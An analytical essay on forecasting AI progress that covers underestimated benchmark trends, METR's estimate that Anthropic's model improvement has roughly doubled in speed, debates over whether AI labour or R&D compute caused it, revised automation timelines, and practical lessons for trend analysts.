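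An analyst in 2018 could have spotted the problem without a larger dataset by calculating how fast spending had to grow to sustain the trend. If FLOP per dollar improved 1.35-fold a year, spending had to grow 8.5-fold a year for compute to grow 11.5-fold. At that rate, the cost of a training run would have risen from a hypothetical $10 million to $1 trillion in less than five and a half years.

### Forecasts that were too slow

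Since early 2025 most forecasters have made the opposite mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. Benjamin Todd also scored his own forecasts:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
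|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
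| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and progress has run at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very fast progress. The misses in the table are not independent, since one underestimated trend could have caused most of them.

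Todd blames much of his error on having to choose between two trends. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old and new rates. On Epoch AI's capability index, those rates were 6 and 14 points a year. Over 18 months, the slower trend gives 9 points and the faster one 21. Splitting the difference gives 15, which is a reasonable average but matches neither trend. A better forecast would have given both outcomes and a probability for each.

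He also misread the early part of exponential curves. If a benchmark score doubles every year and rises from 2% to 4% in one year, it will rise from about 10% to 20% a couple of years later. Someone who expects the same two-point gain each year will predict a rise from 10% to 12%.

### Did new sources replace exhausted ones?

In March 2025 Todd listed four drivers of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, and the software that lets models work as agents. He expected all four to keep working through 2028, and so far they have. He was therefore more accurate about which drivers would continue than about how fast they would produce progress.

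Pretraining stalled for a time, though of all the sources it looked most like one that had run out. OpenAI's pretraining loss stayed flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, while reinforcement learning and longer reasoning seemed to drive progress instead. The loss then began to fall quickly in February 2026. That recovery may also have hidden the slowdown that Epoch AI expected once developers finished the first rapid scale-up of reinforcement learning.

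On this reading, one source of progress took over from another twice in about three years. If such changes happen at random at that average rate, there is a 26% chance of none in the next two years. The true uncertainty is larger, because two events are too few to estimate the rate reliably. Some predicted slowdowns also cannot be tested yet. For example, the model that ties time horizon to compute predicts little slowdown before about 2028.

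A total's growth can also speed up when each of its parts grows at a constant rate. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased. If one company grows 3.5-fold and another tenfold, their total grows 4.8-fold when the faster company has 20% of revenue and 8.7-fold when it has 80%. This acceleration ends once the faster company makes up nearly all of the total.

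### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that AI is now speeding up its own development comes from inside Anthropic. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

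Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely examine Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can examine the published growth rates but must take much of METR's explanation for them on trust.

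METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the capability index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, so the interval leaves out uncertainty from the choice of method.

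When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because the earlier figures for Anthropic's models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the speed-up is more than a one-time jump at Mythos, the model family Anthropic introduced in April 2026 above Opus, previously its largest. He writes that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no change in the underlying pace, but he thinks adding Anthropic's internal models rules this out. Adding them also raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

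A jump and a faster trend could both be real. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong user who redrew METR's chart found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. That fit leaves out Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models. METR's recent trend line rises 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before the speed-up. Applying each ratio to that earlier rate shows how much the choice matters:

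| Reading of the data | Speed relative to the earlier rate | Points gained in two more years |
|---|---|---|
| One-time jump, then the old pace | 1.0 | 31 |
| Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | 34 |
| All developers included | 1.4 | 43 |
| Jump plus a faster trend | 1.63 | 50 |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | 58 |
| Highest alternative analysis | 2.9 | 89 |

Anthropic's earlier estimate was similar to METR's. In August the company said in a public document that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. Still, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated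 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How much faster would researchers have to be?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025.

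If this is right, AI must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Effective compute grows through both training compute and software, so if training compute keeps its old pace, software progress has to more than double for the total to grow twice as fast. Cotra estimates that software progress must be two to three times as fast. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

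The exact figure depends on how the analyst splits past progress. Suppose that training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, or 0.62 orders of magnitude:

| Past software progress per year | Past total (orders of magnitude) | Doubled total | Software progress needed, relative to before | Labour needed, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.10 | 2.20 | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 10x | 1.62 | 3.25 | 2.6 times | 7 times |

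Each figure in the last column is the square of the one before it, because Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally and that only labour has increased. Her own range is a four- to ninefold increase in labour. She raises this to perhaps tenfold because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new pace.

Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain from internal models, but such reports may be unreliable. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain strictly, as AI help worth as much as making employees four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote it, thought even a fourfold gain was very unlikely at the time.

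METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) offers more direct evidence from a small experiment. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. If Fable 5 made researchers ten times as fast as they would be without AI, Opus 4.6 must already have made them 5.6 times as fast. METR couldn't check this because nobody in the pilot worked without AI. Optimising a program is also easier to score than most research, so the gain may not carry over to harder decisions such as which experiments to run.

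### Tadepalli's case for R&D compute

METR's finding about training compute leaves open the possibility that R&D compute grew faster, as Tadepalli argues. In his model, the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45, so the extra progress from one more unit of compute is proportional to:

(labour / R&D compute)^0.55

If AI makes labour four times as productive, this benefit more than doubles. It then falls as the developer adds R&D compute, and returns to its old level once compute has also quadrupled. A developer that pays a constant price for compute should therefore increase both inputs by the same factor. The table shows what happens if it increases compute by less, with both inputs measured relative to their old trends:

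| Labour | R&D compute | Pace of software progress | AI labour's log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 4x | 4.0x | 55% |
| 4x | 2x | 2.9x | 71% |
| 4x | 1.5x | 2.6x | 81% |
| 4x | 1x | 2.1x | 100% |

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, explains how Tadepalli applies the model to METR's estimate. He divides METR's 80% in the ratio 55 to 45, which gives 44% to AI and 36% to R&D compute, and leaves the other 20% unexplained. He also cites a researcher METR interviewed, who said that code was no longer a bottleneck but ideas and compute still were.

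This calculation assumes that extra compute costs no more per unit than existing compute. Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals suggest the cost rises as compute grows. If the cost of an extra unit is proportional to R&D compute^m, labour's share of the combined gain becomes (0.55 + m) / (1 + m). That share reaches 80% when m = 1.25, which means the cost of an extra unit rises about 2.4-fold each time compute doubles. Barlark gives Tadepalli's own figure as about 2.5-fold.

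Tadepalli's argument that 80% is too high for AI labour alone is stronger than his conclusion that AI's share is below half, which takes much less to overturn. If each doubling of R&D compute raised its cost by 15%, labour's share of the combined gain would be 62.5%, and 62.5% of METR's 80% is exactly half of the whole acceleration.

Anthropic may also have been slow to move compute into research. In the model, labour's share reaches 80% if the company made less than a third of the ideal adjustment on a log scale. Tadepalli finds such a small adjustment hard to believe after a full year, since allocating compute is one of the main decisions a frontier developer makes. The exponents are also uncertain, but he argues that labour's should, if anything, be lower than 0.55, because developers spend less on staff than on R&D compute.

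METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. If AI also gets credit for the compute it gave Anthropic a reason to buy, then AI caused the whole fourfold gain in the first row of the table. If R&D compute had stayed on its old trend, AI would still have produced a 2.1-fold gain.

For a forecast, the second question matters more, because labour and compute have different limits. If AI doubles research labour again in each of the next three years, and R&D compute also doubles each year relative to its old trend, software progress becomes eight times as fast. If compute instead follows its old trend, progress becomes only 3.1 times as fast. On METR's reading, the acceleration is repeatable as long as each generation of models adds enough labour, whereas on Tadepalli's reading, about half of it also depends on faster growth in R&D compute.

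METR did not foresee a significant bottleneck in experimental compute over the next 12 months. Tadepalli agrees, but only because Anthropic can keep adding compute. Doing so will get harder once the leading developers can no longer raise their share of the world's AI compute, which Epoch AI thinks could happen within a few years.

Figures for Anthropic's R&D compute before and after October 2025 could settle much of the dispute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public metrics, including how the company allocates its compute, and gives a snapshot of current values. One snapshot can't show how fast R&D compute has grown, but regular updates could.

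### Google's steady trend and the gap to real work

If capable AI speeds up research everywhere, other leading developers should also be accelerating. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment.

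This is strong evidence against assuming that Anthropic's speed-up applies to the whole industry, but weaker evidence against a speed-up at Anthropic itself, which may have better internal models or use them more. Google's position changed within weeks. The News International reported in late November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google's lab, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in recent gains.

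In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He compares time horizons projected from capability scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the projection is 26.7 hours, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply real-work horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

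Part of this gap may come from the projection. The 26.7 hours was converted from index scores, not measured directly, and Todd thought progress was on track for a horizon of about six hours by the end of 2026. Six hours is still 30 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Naam discusses the objection that real work also includes tasks nobody could complete as requested. If 15% of requests are impossible, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The measured horizon could then be very short even for a model that handles most feasible tasks well.

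A constant gap would delay milestones without changing the growth rate. At one doubling every three months, a 33-fold gap would delay them by about 15 months. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening because OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than projected between June and October. A widening gap would mean a lower growth rate, but the evidence is only four months of data from one company.

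*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), published in September before METR's assessment, estimates that the feedback loop in AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain its own acceleration. This corresponds to a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, compared with about 0.6 in the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues. At that strength, the loop would raise software's long-run log growth rate by only 11% to 25%. Naam acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

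### The AI Futures Project's new dates

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast much earlier after METR's assessment. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish forecaster, gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace all human researchers at an AI company would arrive before 2029. By November, all the forecast's authors expected it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

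Lifland and colleagues interpret METR's result as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which matches 80% of a doubling on a log scale (2^0.8 is about 1.7). In the most aggressive version of their August forecast, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. They investigated why their model was wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

Tadepalli's 44% would give 2^0.44, or about 1.4, for AI labour alone. A model adjusted to match that figure would probably give later dates, unless it also included the extra R&D compute. The other methods in the November update depend less on METR's estimate and mostly give somewhat later dates. For example, extending Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027, and extending employees' self-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028.

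METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the new dates, so the dates do not independently confirm it. An analyst who counts both as evidence of fast progress will count most of the same evidence twice.

### Practical lessons for the analyst

1. **Refit the old years before calling a lower estimate a slowdown.** Use the same selection of models before and after the suspected change. If a larger dataset lowers the growth rate in both periods, the original estimate was too high.

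2. **Fit a jump and a change in slope separately.** New data may take a long time to distinguish them. Epoch AI's interval for Claude Fable 5 is seven points wide. If Anthropic's index has similar uncertainty, trends of 15 and 29 points a year will differ by that much after six months, but trends of 25 and 29 will take almost two years.

3. **Keep rival trends as separate cases.** Give each a probability and update it as new models arrive. Averaging them can produce a forecast that no case supports, as Todd's experience shows.

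4. **Put a date on every predicted slowdown.** The prediction should also name the source and say how much growth will fall. Otherwise a recovery elsewhere can hide a correct prediction, and a forecaster can keep postponing a wrong one.

5. **Leave room for unknown successors.** A separate case with a new source is better than raising every known source's growth rate, because its probability and size are then open to criticism.

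6. **Say what would change if a source stopped.** "AI accounts for 80%" is not enough for a forecast. The analyst should calculate progress with R&D compute held to its old trend, and again with AI's contribution to labour held constant.

7. **Compare developers and real work.** A speed-up at one company may come from better models, more compute or a change in what it measures. Similar acceleration at several developers, on both benchmarks and everyday research tasks, would be much better evidence of a repeatable source.
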